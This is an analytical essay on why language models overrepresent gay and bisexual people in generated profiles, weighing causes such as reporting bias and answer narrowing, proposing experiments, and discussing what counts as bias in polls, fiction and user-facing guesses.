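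Linguists call a category "marked" when it gets an explicit label and the default gets none. English, for example, marks the plural with an "-s" and adds nothing to the singular. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) applies this concept to social groups and notes that American texts usually leave out the race of White people but often mention it for everyone else. The study covers race and gender, but the same reasoning applies to sexual orientation. A biography may say that a man is gay, but if he is straight, it will probably mention his wife without stating his orientation.

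A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 7 percent of people are sexual minorities, and that writers state the orientation of 20 percent of them but of only 0.5 percent of everyone else. The minority share of all stated orientations is then:

(0.07 × 0.20) / (0.07 × 0.20 + 0.93 × 0.005) = 0.014 / 0.01865 ≈ 75 percent

A model that learned these frequencies would make three quarters of its characters gay or bisexual whenever it had to state an orientation. In the example, writers mention a minority orientation 40 times as often as a heterosexual one. For a model to reach the 93 percent that GPT-4o-mini gave for men's names, writers would have to mention it nearly 180 times as often. The study's temperature setting of 0.7 narrows that gap a little, because it would raise the probability of the likelier of two answers from 75 to 83 percent.

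*Llama 2* (2023) counts identity terms in the text Meta used to train an earlier generation of its models. The five most common terms for sexual orientation all referred to LGBTQ+ identities. This is only limited evidence that the text describes many LGBTQ people, because an article about marriage law can use the word "gay" many times without describing anyone. *Queer People are People First* (2023) notes that the filtering of C4, a large collection of web text, was more likely to remove documents containing words such as "gay" or "lesbian". Filters like this would weaken the training text's effect on how often models name sexual minorities.

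Models also don't simply copy the frequencies in their training text. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colors of objects and concluded that very large ones can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) says that models overcome the bias only to some extent. Writing a profile is a different task from naming the typical color of a banana, though, because it requires a plausible sentence about one person rather than a fact. A model could give the correct share of gay adults when asked and still continue "she identifies as" with "bisexual", because writers seldom use that phrase for straight women.

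Unlike the other explanations, reporting bias also predicts the shortage of same-sex couples in love stories. Fiction is full of straight couples but rarely calls them heterosexual. A model can draw on all these couples when it writes a love story, but when it has to name an orientation, it draws on text where the word "heterosexual" is rare.

The questionnaire study is harder to explain this way, because most models nearly always wrote "heterosexual" on its form. They may have done so because Amidei and colleagues put the orientation field before the biography. Forms and data tables have an entry for everyone, so the majority label is probably much more common in them than in prose. Neither team tested this.

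Age is another difficulty. With the same made-up rates, and a true minority share of 2 percent among Baby Boomers and 21 percent in Generation Z, sexual minorities would make up 45 and 91 percent of stated orientations. GPT-4o-mini's shares with generation labels were 2 and 98 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that little training text depicts older people as sexual minorities. That would help explain the low figure for Boomers, but it would also mean that writers treat older gay people very differently from younger ones.

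### The list of options

The profile prompt offered three orientations, two of which were minority orientations. A model that picked at random would describe 67 percent of people as gay or bisexual, in equal numbers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the list may have made some answers more salient.

The order of the options in a list influences which ones models choose. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the order was enough to push answers closer to an even split. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), models that had to pick evenly from a set such as "left, right, up, down, fire" chose some words more than others, and reordering the set changed which words they chose most.

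Random choice is still a poor explanation for the profiles, because a second list in the same prompt serves as a control. It offered six answers for religion, four of which (Muslim, Jewish, Hindu and Buddhist) are minority religions in the United States. Random choice would again select one of these four 67 percent of the time, but GPT-4o-mini did so for only 19 of the 1,000 people it described from men's and women's names. So a list of mostly minority options doesn't by itself produce mostly minority answers.

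The order of the options also explains little. It was the same in every request, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet made most men gay and most women bisexual. The same list produced almost no sexual minorities among people labeled Baby Boomers. Two models in the questionnaire study produced very high shares of LGBTQ+ people without any list of options.

The wording of the list may explain why GPT-4o-mini described no women as homosexual. The list offered "homosexual" and not "lesbian", the more usual word for a gay woman. But Command R+ had the same list and described 81 percent of women as homosexual, so the wording can't have had the same effect on every model.

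### Raters who favor inclusive answers

Wang and colleagues suggest that raters may have favored answers with sexual minorities in them, in an effort to promote inclusivity. In the standard mathematical description of preference training, the ideal result is:

new odds = old odds × e^(Δr/β)

Here Δr is the difference in reward between two answers, and β sets how strongly the training penalizes departures from the original model. If β is 0.1 and a minority answer earns 0.5 more reward, its odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. A model that had made 10 percent of people gay or bisexual would then make 94 percent of people gay or bisexual. Actual training only approximates this result, but the formula shows that even a weak preference among raters could produce a large shift if it were consistent.

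Raters would also need occasions to express such a preference. A rater probably seldom sees two profiles that differ only in orientation, so the model would have to generalize from other cases, such as warm answers about gay people. That is possible, but the other attributes in the profiles don't suggest a general tendency toward inclusion. GPT-4o-mini included no lesbians or Hindus in the 1,000 profiles it wrote from men's and women's names. In the questionnaire study, 99 percent of GPT-4o's people were White, and none of the five models' populations from the original answers included Muslims or Jews.

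Raters might have cared about sexual orientation in particular. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B had already had preference training before either study, and they still made nearly everyone heterosexual when given the original questionnaire answers. If that training had pushed the models toward minority answers in general, the share of sexual minorities should have been higher with those answers too. Preference training could explain both results only if it had this effect mainly in prose descriptions, or only when the prompt lists minority options.

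Comparing a model before and after preference training would be a more direct test. Jang and colleagues did this with abstract choices, such as A or B, and found that training had a large effect on how varied the answers were. That result doesn't show whether training makes answers more inclusive.

### Training that narrows the answers

Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent probability, and ran the request 200 times. The model chose A every time. It switched to B when they swapped the percentages, so the instruction did affect its choice. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 percent of runs.

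The model could describe distributions that it failed to produce when it answered one request at a time. The researchers measured its errors by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and intended shares. The distance is 0 when the shares match perfectly and 1 when they don't overlap. For example, a model that always answers A when it should do so 70 percent of the time scores 0.30. The average distance over five tasks was 0.52 when the model had to pick one answer per request and 0.03 when it had to write out the whole distribution in one reply.

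GPT-4o's answers also varied little when it simulated survey respondents. The researchers gave it a description of a person and an opinion question with five possible answers, and repeated each combination 50 times. In 57 percent of the combinations, all 50 answers were identical.

This narrowing appears to come mainly from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In each of three model families, the assistant version had a larger average error than the version that had only learned to predict text. OLMo-2, a family whose developers released the full training process, shows how the error grows at each stage:

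| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 0.24 |
| After training on example answers | 0.32 |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers | 0.41 |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.44 |

Preference training is only part of the cause, since the error had already grown before that stage. The error was also larger in the assistant version of a Mistral model than in the original, although the model's published training process includes no reinforcement learning from human feedback. Extra training on ordinary text didn't have this effect in Qwen2.5. Training on trillions more tokens of such text slightly reduced the original model's error, from 0.20 to 0.17, while the assistant version's error was 0.54.

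A model can also overproduce an answer that should be rare. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small Qwen model to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5 percent of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8 percent. Further training aimed at this problem reduced the figure to 4.1 percent. The model could usually state the distributions correctly. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) also reports that models can reason correctly about a coin's bias while their own flips stay biased, and *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the problem as one of execution, not knowledge. So a model that can quote Gallup's figures may still write profiles that don't match them.

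None of these experiments involved sexual orientation, and a request to describe Juan doesn't specify any distribution. But suppose narrowing works the same way in profiles and training raises the odds of each answer to, for example, the sixth power. A 60 percent chance of a minority answer would then become 92 percent, and a 40 percent chance would become 8 percent. A realistic 10 percent chance would shrink to about two in a million.

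Narrowing can therefore produce extreme results in either direction. It would explain Llama 3.1 70B's opposite results in the profile and questionnaire studies if the two prompts had different most likely answers. But it can't explain why a minority answer was the most likely one before narrowing.

The narrowing was also incomplete. GPT-4o-mini still described a mix of gay, bisexual and heterosexual men when given the same request for "a man" 50 times. It wrote a new description each time, and differences early in the text may have led to different orientations. The name prompts allow a further check because each name had five descriptions. If all five usually have the same orientation, much of the variety in the totals comes from differences between names.

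### Traits that come earlier in the profile

Each word a model writes depends on the words before it, so traits chosen early in a profile can affect later ones. The profile prompt asked for occupation, class, religion and politics before orientation, and the example printed in the paper gives the last three of these in that order. A model may be more likely to write "bisexual" after describing someone as a liberal graphic designer than after describing them as a conservative accountant.

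Command R+ fits this idea well. The table shows its results for prompts with a group label.

| Label | Conservative | Heterosexual |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 28% |
| Asian | 2% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 16% | 50% |
| White | 60% | 90% |
| Women | 18% | 38% |
| Men | 70% | 74% |

Among the four ethnic groups, those with a larger share of conservatives also have a larger share of heterosexual people, and the same is true of the two sexes. These are group totals, so they don't show whether the same people were both conservative and heterosexual. The model could have separate stereotypes about White people's politics and their sexual orientation.

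The other models often made liberal people heterosexual. All 48 people labeled Hispanic that Claude described were liberal, and 38 of them were heterosexual. GPT-4o-mini's Boomers were mostly liberal, and almost all were heterosexual. A model can also name many sexual minorities without giving people creative jobs. When asked for "a man", Claude described 50 engineers, all of them gay or bisexual.

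The questionnaire study gives stronger evidence for association because the researchers changed the input. Changing only the psychoticism answers turned Claude's mostly heterosexual population into a mostly LGBTQ+ one. But politics and orientation can also move in opposite directions. At the highest neuroticism score, the share of progressives in Claude's profiles rose from 9 to 21 percent while the LGBTQ+ share fell. In GPT-4o's profiles, both shares rose.

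Politics also differed greatly between the two studies. Claude made more than 90 percent of people with common first names liberal, but it made 91 percent of people centrist when given the original questionnaire answers. Llama 3.1 70B made about 1 percent of people conservative in the first study and 33 or 43 percent in the second (the text and table in the paper by Amidei and colleagues give different figures). Politics probably didn't determine orientation in the questionnaire study, because the political field came after orientation in the form. More likely, each prompt evoked a different kind of person, with matching politics and orientation.

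Accurately associating liberal politics with being LGBTQ would not be enough to produce the excess, because about one in five American liberals is LGBTQ. A model would have to exaggerate the association several times over, or give less varied answers after the association had made a minority orientation the most likely one.

### Which causes fit both the high and the low results

The table shows how well each cause accounts for four of the main findings.

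| Cause | High shares with first names | Near-zero shares in questionnaires | Few same-sex couples in stories | Heterosexual Baby Boomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting bias | Yes | Only if forms differ from prose | Yes | Partly |
| Option list | Partly, up to 67% | Yes, but not GPT-4o's 30% | Yes | No |
| Raters who favor inclusion | Yes | No | No | No |
| Narrowed answers | If a minority answer leads | If "heterosexual" leads | If a straight couple leads | If "heterosexual" leads |
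| Trait association | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Not for GPT-4o-mini |

Reporting bias followed by narrowing explains most of the pattern with the fewest extra assumptions. In the made-up example, reporting bias produced a minority share of 75 percent. Narrowing that only squared the odds would raise this to 90 percent, close to what the models produced. Association best explains the cases where a small change to the prompt reversed the result, as with Claude's questionnaires and the word "Boomer".

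Of the possible main causes, rater preference fits the evidence worst, because it would push models toward minority answers everywhere. It could still have contributed. If reporting bias had left a model near an even split, a weak preference among raters could have put the minority answer ahead, and narrowing would then have made the model give that answer much more often.

### An experiment that could separate them

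The experiment would need a model whose developers have released a version from every stage of training, as with OLMo-2. Researchers would run the profile prompt on each version and calculate the share of sexual minorities for many kinds of people, including some groups that the earliest version makes mostly heterosexual and some that it makes mostly gay or bisexual. They could then fit a line:

log odds after training = a + k × log odds before training

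Rater preference would change *a*, which shifts every group in the same direction. Narrowing would raise *k* above 1, which moves each group further from an even split in the direction it already leans. The next table shows how much the results would differ.

| Minority share before | After narrowing (k = 3) | After a preference that multiplies the odds by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 53% |
| 30% | 7% | 81% |
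| 70% | 93% | 96% |

Groups that start out mostly heterosexual are the most informative, because narrowing would lower their minority share and an inclusive preference would raise it. Jang and colleagues also took the difference between a model's weights before and after training and added only a fraction of it, such as a quarter or a half, to the earlier version. This method could make the comparison finer. If the minority share rose steadily as the fraction grew, even in groups that began mostly heterosexual, that would suggest a preference for minority answers.

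To test the other causes, the researchers would change one part of the prompt at a time:

- They could offer the three options in all six possible orders, replace them with "heterosexual" and "not heterosexual", or leave the list out. Random choice predicts 67 percent with three options and 50 percent with two.
- They could ask for the orientation before the description instead of after it. If forms and prose differ in how often they mention heterosexuality, the minority share should fall.
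- They could specify the person's politics and job. If association drives the result, conservative accountants should have a much lower minority share than liberal artists, and fixing these traits should remove most of the variation between prompts.

With 400 profiles for each version of the prompt, the margin of error would be at most about 5 percentage points, which is small compared with the differences the causes would produce. The same models should also write love stories, so that a difference between stories and profiles could not be due to different models.

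Testing for reporting bias requires examining the training text. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open collection of three trillion tokens (words or word fragments) in which researchers could count how often writers call a particular person gay, bisexual or straight. A model trained on that text should show a similar mix before any assistant training. For a causal test, researchers could continue training two copies of the model on the same biographies, except that only the first copy's version would mention that the straight people are straight. If reporting bias is the cause, the first copy should name fewer sexual minorities than the second.

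Outside researchers can't run the whole experiment on the models that showed the excess. Anthropic and OpenAI don't release intermediate versions of their models, and *Dolma* notes that almost nothing is publicly known about the text used to train Claude. Researchers could use an open model instead, but it might not show the excess, so they would first have to repeat the original name experiment on it.

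## Under which definitions is the excess a bias?

The excess is a bias if "bias" means a systematic departure from population figures. If it means unfair treatment, the profiles alone are not enough to decide, because unfairness depends on how people use them. Researchers use the word in both senses, sometimes in the same paper.

### What the word can mean

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard. A statistical bias is a deviation from the true population value, and a moral bias is a deviation from a moral norm. The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In their examples, women made up 7.8 percent of American aerospace engineers and 97 percent of speech and language pathologists, so both professions differed from the population. Calling either difference a moral bias also requires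 a view of what the share ought to be, which labor statistics do not provide.

GPT-4o-mini's result is clearly a statistical bias if the standard is the US population. The model might show much less bias compared with its training text, since writers may state minority orientations far more often than heterosexual ones. Danks and London make a similar point about a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh, which may have no statistical bias relative to Pittsburgh but a large one relative to the whole country.

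An older definition is stricter. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum (1996), whom Wang and colleagues quote, call computer systems biased when they "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favor of others. The excess is systematic, but it is hard to say whom it discriminates against. A heterosexual man loses nothing when a model makes an invented man gay. He might lose something if a company designed its services around such profiles and neglected customers like him. By this definition, the excess becomes a bias only when someone uses the output in a way that unfairly disadvantages real people.

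The philosopher Thomas Kelly tries to cover all these cases in his book *Bias* (2022). *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) summarizes his view as being that bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. A genuine norm requires a polling company's sample to mirror the electorate, but it is doubtful that any norm requires a hundred invented people to match Gallup's figures. Kelly's account also helps explain why people disagree about bias, since each person judges by the norms they accept. Someone who thinks invented people should mirror the country will call GPT-4o-mini's profiles biased, while someone who thinks they need only be believable may see nothing wrong with them.

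Some systematic departures from a standard do not seem to be biases. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes a basketball referee who misapplies one rule and penalizes the wrong player, equally often for both teams. The referee is incompetent but favors neither team. The excess could be an error of this kind. If training makes a model repeat whichever answer was already the most likely, the same fault makes its Baby Boomers heterosexual and its Millennials bisexual, and it need not involve any tendency to favor sexual minorities.

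Johnson defends a neutral alternative, the functional account, on which a bias is anything that settles a question the evidence leaves open. Human vision, for example, relies on the assumption that light comes from above to tell bumps from hollows. A first name doesn't establish a person's orientation, but the profile prompt requires an answer. On this account, every model that answers has a bias, even one that matches Gallup's figures exactly, and a separate theory is needed to determine which biases are bad.

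Philosophers disagree about whether the word "bias" can be neutral in this way. In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) argues against a non-pejorative sense of the word. Kelly replies in *In defense of bias* (2025) that not all non-evaluative uses are mistakes. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that calling an algorithm biased, at least in policy and advocacy, amounts to a moral demand that others repair it, stop using it or compensate its victims. For a measure that supports no such demand, "deviation" would be a clearer name than "deviation bias".

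In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) ask researchers who study bias to explain which behavior is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 32 percent had no apparent moral concern behind them and 16 percent gave only a vague motivation or none. Their list of representational harms includes language that misrepresents the distribution of social groups in the population. This category doesn't specify a direction, so it covers an excess as well as a shortage.

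However, showing that the excess fits a category of bias does not show who it harms. The mix of orientations in GPT-4o-mini's profiles supports a claim of harm better than the total does. The model wrote no lesbians in 550 profiles of women, which leaves out a real group, and made nearly all of the women bisexual, which is a stereotype. Both complaints would still apply if the total share of sexual minorities were correct.

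### What Wang and colleagues claim

Wang and colleagues measure stereotype bias against an ideal reference, which is a target that people choose, such as equal treatment of all groups. They measure deviation bias against an empirical reference, which comes from real-world data. The two references can conflict. Surveys find about ten times as many LGBTQ people among adults under 30 as among those over 65, so a model that made 10 percent of people sexual minorities at every age would treat the generations equally but contradict the surveys.

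In a footnote, the researchers call their measure of deviation "purely descriptive". They warn that real distributions may reflect social inequities, so reproducing them is not necessarily desirable, and that a model can match the real shares while still producing harmful stereotypes. They add that survey figures may reflect biases in how people identify themselves.

They are less cautious in their discussion, where they describe a "consistent sexual orientation bias" and say the overrepresentation shows a need to inspect training data and reconsider how developers align their models. That recommendation may be sound, but it does not follow from a descriptive measure. It also requires a reason to want a different share of LGBTQ people in the text, and that reason depends on how the model is used.

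### A simulated sample of voters

Suppose a researcher asks a model to invent 1,000 American voters and then asks each one about a policy. The purpose of the exercise is to estimate what real voters think, so the population standard applies in full. The size of the error from a wrong share is easy to calculate:

error = (p − p*) × d

Here p is the share of sexual minorities in the sample, p* is their share among real voters, and d is the difference in support between sexual minorities and everyone else. With the earlier figures (80 percent support among sexual minorities, 50 percent among everyone else, and a real share of 10 percent), a sample that is 90 percent sexual minorities overestimates support by 24 points, and a sample with none underestimates it by 3.

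The formula treats excess and shortage alike. The excess affects the total more here only because a share of 10 percent can rise much further than it can fall. A sample with no sexual minorities is also useless for learning what they think.

A correct total does not show that a model is unbiased either. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) gives the example of a poll that covers only one city, which happens to be representative of the country, so a biased process produces an unbiased result. A model could similarly reach 10 percent by making a tenth of every age group gay or bisexual. The total would be right, but the sample would have several times too many gay or bisexual people among its oldest voters and too few among its youngest.

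An excess in a sample isn't always a mistake. Pollsters sometimes interview extra members of a small group on purpose, so that they have enough answers to analyze, and then give each of those answers less weight in the total. They can do this because they know the group's real share of the population. A researcher who doesn't notice that a model overrepresents LGBTQ people can't make that correction.

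### A single short story

Suppose a user asks for a story about a woman who inherits a lighthouse, and the model makes her bisexual. If she is the only main character, the share of sexual minorities among the main characters is 100 percent, and it would be zero if she were straight. No story with one main character can have a share of 10 percent, so the population standard can't be used to distinguish a good story from a bad one.

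Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, argue that bias depends on where and for what purpose people use an algorithm, as well as on its code. They discuss a program for predicting student success that could be unbiased at one university and biased at another. The same reasoning suggests that a story needs different standards from a poll. Readers can judge a story by whether its LGBTQ characters fit the request and the plot, and whether they are more than stereotypes. A user who asked for a husband and wife and got two wives could fairly complain, but only because the model ignored the request.

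A single story with a sexual minority main character provides some evidence about the model. A model that makes 90 percent of its main characters sexual minorities is nine times as likely to write such a story as a model that makes 10 percent of them sexual minorities. This is a reason to collect more stories, but not to fault the first one. With thousands of stories, a researcher can calculate the share of main characters who are sexual minorities and compare it with the share in the population. The comparison does not show whether fiction should match the population.

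### A guess about José

In the third case, a chat program guesses the sexual orientation of a real user named José, perhaps to choose which dating advice to show.

A first name says almost nothing about orientation, so assume that the guess is unrelated to the truth. If p is the real share of sexual minorities among users and q is the share that the program labels as such, the probability of a correct guess is:

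accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The table shows the results when 10 percent of users are sexual minorities. The last row uses GPT-4o-mini's share for men's names.

| Users labeled as sexual minorities | Representation ratio | Correct for all users | Correct for sexual minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| 10% | 1 | 82% | 10% |
| 93% | 9.3 | 16% | 93% |

The program in the middle row matches the population's proportions exactly but misclassifies 18 of every 100 users. It labels nine straight people as gay or bisexual and nine gay or bisexual people as straight. Always guessing "heterosexual" is more accurate overall, but it misclassifies every user who belongs to a sexual minority. The middle program would score best on a deviation measure, although nine in ten of the people it labels as sexual minorities are straight.

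Even a correct guess can do harm. José may not have told anyone, and a relative could learn it from the advice on the screen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints from non-comparative ones. José's is non-comparative because it does not depend on how the program treats anyone else, and he would have reason to object even if it intruded on every user equally.

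The program should usually not guess unless José has mentioned the subject or asked for a guess. A measure of deviation can penalize a program for not guessing, as in the profile study, which counted some of Claude's refusals as deviations.

### Tests that separate facts from values

The profile prompt does not say whether the person should be typical of the population, suitable for a story or a guess about someone real. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, a different team from the one behind the profile study, have a category for prompts like this. They divide fairness tests into three kinds:

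- Descriptive tests ask about facts, such as which of two countries had a higher percentage of Christians in 2010.
- Normative tests ask what ought to happen, such as who should get a loan, and depend on values that the researchers need to state.
- Correlation tests leave open whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. An example is asking a model to complete "The woman worked as".

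More than half of the 37 sets of fairness tests the team reviewed included correlation tests, and the profile prompt is also a test of this type. The team considers such tests useful for finding patterns worth investigating, but too underspecified to show whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should. For a descriptive version of the profile test, researchers could ask the model what share of American men identify as gay or bisexual. For a normative version, they could ask whether an advertising campaign with six couples should include a same-sex couple, and they would have to defend the answer they counted as right.

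*Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) also separates the two kinds of question. Its factual questions come from 19 real-world social indicators, and models that promote diversity without regard to accuracy score lower on them. Its other questions test fairness in everyday situations. The two kinds are scored separately, so a model cannot make up for a wrong statistic by being inclusive.

Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, go further and ask both kinds of question about the same case. They wrote 697 scenarios, each with two equally qualified candidates, one from a privileged group and one from a marginalized group. In one version, the model predicts who is likely to be chosen, and in the other it decides who should be. The main measure is:

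separation = equal treatment when deciding − equal treatment when predicting

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.55 on average, which is what a model would score if it treated the candidates equally in 80 percent of decisions and 25 percent of predictions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52. Both models predicted discrimination much more often than they discriminated in their own decisions. GPT-5.5 hardly distinguished between the two tasks, scoring −0.14 when the prompt for decisions told it to pick one candidate and 0.02 without that instruction.

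When forced to choose between identical candidates, all six models in the study also favored the one listed first. With the effect of order averaged out, they leaned toward the marginalized candidate. A test that always listed the privileged candidate first could have made the same models appear to favor that candidate.

These scenarios show that some models from 2026 respond very differently to questions about what is likely than to questions about what is right, though no scenario measures how often a model makes an invented person gay. If a prompt asked for a profile of "a person chosen at random from the US population", the factual standard would be explicit, and an excess in the answers would clearly be an error.

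### Is it inconsistent to excuse an excess?

Shieh and colleagues treat the near absence of same-sex couples from love stories as a harm. A critic could object that anyone who agrees must also condemn profiles in which heterosexual people are nearly absent. The objection relies on the principle that we should treat like cases alike, which Kelly calls a symmetry norm. Johnson notes that Kelly does not accept the principle without exception, and the review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* restates it as a requirement to treat relevantly similar cases similarly.

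An excess and a shortage are both deviations from the population, so the objection succeeds in that respect. A researcher who reports a representation ratio of 0.28 as a finding should also report a ratio of 9 as a finding.

The two may still do different amounts of harm, because the groups have different positions in society. Danks and London observe that women, unlike men, have historically faced discrimination at work because of their sex, so a shortage of women in a profession is more likely to reflect discrimination than a shortage of men is. They add that men in speech pathology could also face unfair obstacles, and that settling the matter requires a clear moral standard and more facts. Wang, Phan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to language in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They argue that wrongly assuming a Muslim is a terrorist does more harm than wrongly assuming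 an atheist is one, because the first assumption matches an existing stereotype.

For sexual orientation, this argument is a good reason to regard the shortage of same-sex couples in fiction as a more serious harm than the excess of gay characters. A straight reader who sees mostly gay characters in a set of profiles can find straight couples in almost any other collection of stories, while a gay reader may find few same-sex couples elsewhere. The argument doesn't apply to the simulated poll, because its estimate is wrong whichever group is too large.

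The critic may also reject the egalitarian premise. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues against imposing egalitarian accounts of algorithmic bias on others, because such moral demands require public justification. Bhargava and colleagues count equal treatment of equally qualified candidates as the right decision, but acknowledge that supporters of affirmative action might require a preference for the marginalized candidate. Their measure of separation does not depend on which view is right, because it records whether a model's behavior changes between the two tasks, regardless of which candidate it favors.

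Gay people's unequal social position makes a shortage of gay characters in fiction worse than an excess, but it can make an excess of "gay" guesses worse when a program guesses users' sexuality. If José lives with a hostile family, a program that wrongly labels him gay could put him in danger, while one that wrongly labels a gay user straight is less likely to endanger that user.

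## Is the inflated share a correction or a distortion?

In profiles of ordinary Americans, the inflated share is a distortion because it misrepresents the country's population. It also does little to make up for the long absence of LGBTQ people from books and films, since models still wrote very few same-sex couples when asked for love stories. The case for a correction is stronger in fiction, where a higher share would bring the stories closer to reality. But including more LGBTQ characters would not necessarily improve how they are portrayed, and researchers have found that models often write about them in narrow or stereotyped ways.

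### The case for a correction

Models learn from texts that left many people out. *Unequal Voices* refers to a history of bias and systematic censorship in media about queer people, and a model that copied those media would keep leaving them out. GLAAD, an American advocacy organization that has worked on LGBTQ representation for more than 40 years, applies this argument to AI in *Build for Everyone* (2026), its framework for AI companies.

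GLAAD argues that training data on LGBTQ people can be sparse, biased or incomplete, and that designers tend to imagine users who resemble themselves. A few companies' models also power thousands of other products, so one model's omissions can spread widely. GLAAD's president, Sarah Kate Ellis, concludes that "neutrality is no longer an option." On this view, a developer who leaves the data unchanged has still made a choice, because the model will reproduce the gaps in it.

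The framework calls on companies to consult LGBTQ experts early and to train on data that "meaningfully reflect LGBTQ people and lived experiences." It recommends "accurate, inclusive" representation but sets no target share. It also calls on engineers to prevent their systems from ever guessing a user's sexual orientation or gender identity, since more than 60 countries criminalize same-sex relationships. Partnership on AI's *Building AI Systems That Work For Everyone*, which introduces an interview with a GLAAD manager, describes inclusive design as a quality standard that makes products more accurate. These arguments support including LGBTQ people, but they don't justify a model making nine out of ten invented people gay or bisexual.

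Someone who wanted to defend such a share could argue that new texts should compensate for old ones. Suppose that *s* is the share of LGBTQ characters in existing texts, *q* is their share in a model's texts, and *p\** is their share in the population. The amount of new text that would bring the combined share up to *p\** is:

new text / existing text = (p* − s) / (q − p*)

If LGBTQ people make up 2 percent of characters in old texts, 10 percent of the population and 90 percent of characters in a model's texts, one new text for every ten old ones would bring the combined share to the population level (0.08 / 0.80 = 0.1). Any more would overshoot, and equal amounts of old and new text would bring the share to 46 percent. A model with a share of 20 percent would need eight new texts for every ten old ones, so a modest excess could continue for much longer before it overshot.

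Extra LGBTQ characters in model text make up for their scarcity in older writing only when the two are counted together, and nobody reads that combined total. A designer who asks a chatbot for six example customers uses only those six. Compensation makes more sense within a single collection, such as a school's reading list, where whoever compiles it can see what is missing and add it.

### Whether visibility helps

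A different defense is that seeing gay characters makes people less prejudiced. Schiappa, Gregg and Hewes (2006), in *Can One TV Show Make a Difference?*, surveyed 245 university students about *Will & Grace*, an American sitcom with gay lead characters. Students who watched it more often were less prejudiced against gay people, and the link was strongest among those who knew few gay people. The researchers attribute this to parasocial contact, in which viewers can come to know a character much as they would an acquaintance.

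The survey can't show that the program changed anyone's mind, because less prejudiced students may have been more willing to watch it. Even if the program did, the explanation depends on viewers spending many hours with the same characters. Readers spend almost no time with the character in a 200-word profile that ends with "Sexual orientation: Bisexual". They could spend more with one in a long story or a continuing role-play with a chatbot, but the large excess comes from short profiles.

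The excess is also uneven. Two of the models wrote almost no lesbians, and all four made nearly everyone labeled a Baby Boomer heterosexual. The profiles therefore include almost no older lesbians, though they include many young bisexual women. If the purpose were to restore people whom earlier writers left out, there would be at least as much reason to include older lesbians.

The likely cause of the excess further weakens the case that it is a correction. If models name so many sexual minorities because writers seldom mention that someone is straight, the excess comes from the old habit of treating heterosexuality as the default. It would then be a side effect of the omission that GLAAD describes. The excess could still do some good, but there would be no reason to expect it where LGBTQ people are missing, and the shortage of same-sex couples in love stories suggests that it doesn't appear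 there.

### What the public already believes

The main argument for calling the inflated share a distortion is that it misleads readers and researchers about society. Wang and colleagues make a version of this argument when they warn about training new models on skewed output. A researcher might also publish a wrong estimate from a simulated survey, or a reader might overestimate how many people are gay.

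Many readers already overestimate the LGBTQ share of the population. In a 2019 Gallup survey, Americans guessed on average that 23.6 percent of the population was gay or lesbian. Gallup's own estimate at the time was 4.5 percent, which also included bisexual and transgender people. *From millionaires to Muslims, small subgroups of the population seem much larger to many Americans* (Orth, 2022), an article for the polling company YouGov, reported average guesses of 30 percent for gay and lesbian people, 29 percent for bisexual people and 21 percent for transgender people.

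So the 30 percent LGBTQ share that GPT-4o produced from personality questionnaires would not look strange to a typical American. This makes a moderate excess harder to notice than an extreme one. A user will probably notice ten bisexual women in a row but may think three LGBTQ people in ten is about right.

It is tempting to blame such guesses on television or the news. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, offer a more general explanation. They analyzed about 100,000 estimates from 22 countries and found that people overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones, including groups with no political importance. People who are unsure of a percentage appear to move their answer toward a more middling figure that they expect in advance. In a simplified form, the model is:

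log odds of the guess = w × log odds of the perceived share + (1 − w) × log odds of the prior expectation

The weight *w* is larger when people are more certain. Suppose a person has the impression that 10 percent of people are gay, expects an unknown percentage to be around 50, and gives the two equal weight. The odds for 10 percent are 1 to 9 and the odds for 50 percent are 1 to 1, so the guess has odds of 1 to 3, which is 25 percent. By the same rule, the person would guess 75 percent for a group that seems to make up 90 percent.

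A guess of 25 percent is therefore weak evidence that anything has misled the person about gay people in particular. It also doesn't show that people are unaffected by what they read. If model output raised the impression in this example from 10 to 20 percent, the guess would rise from 25 to 33 percent. An experiment could detect a change of that size by randomly assigning readers to sets of profiles with different shares of gay people, then asking for their estimates.

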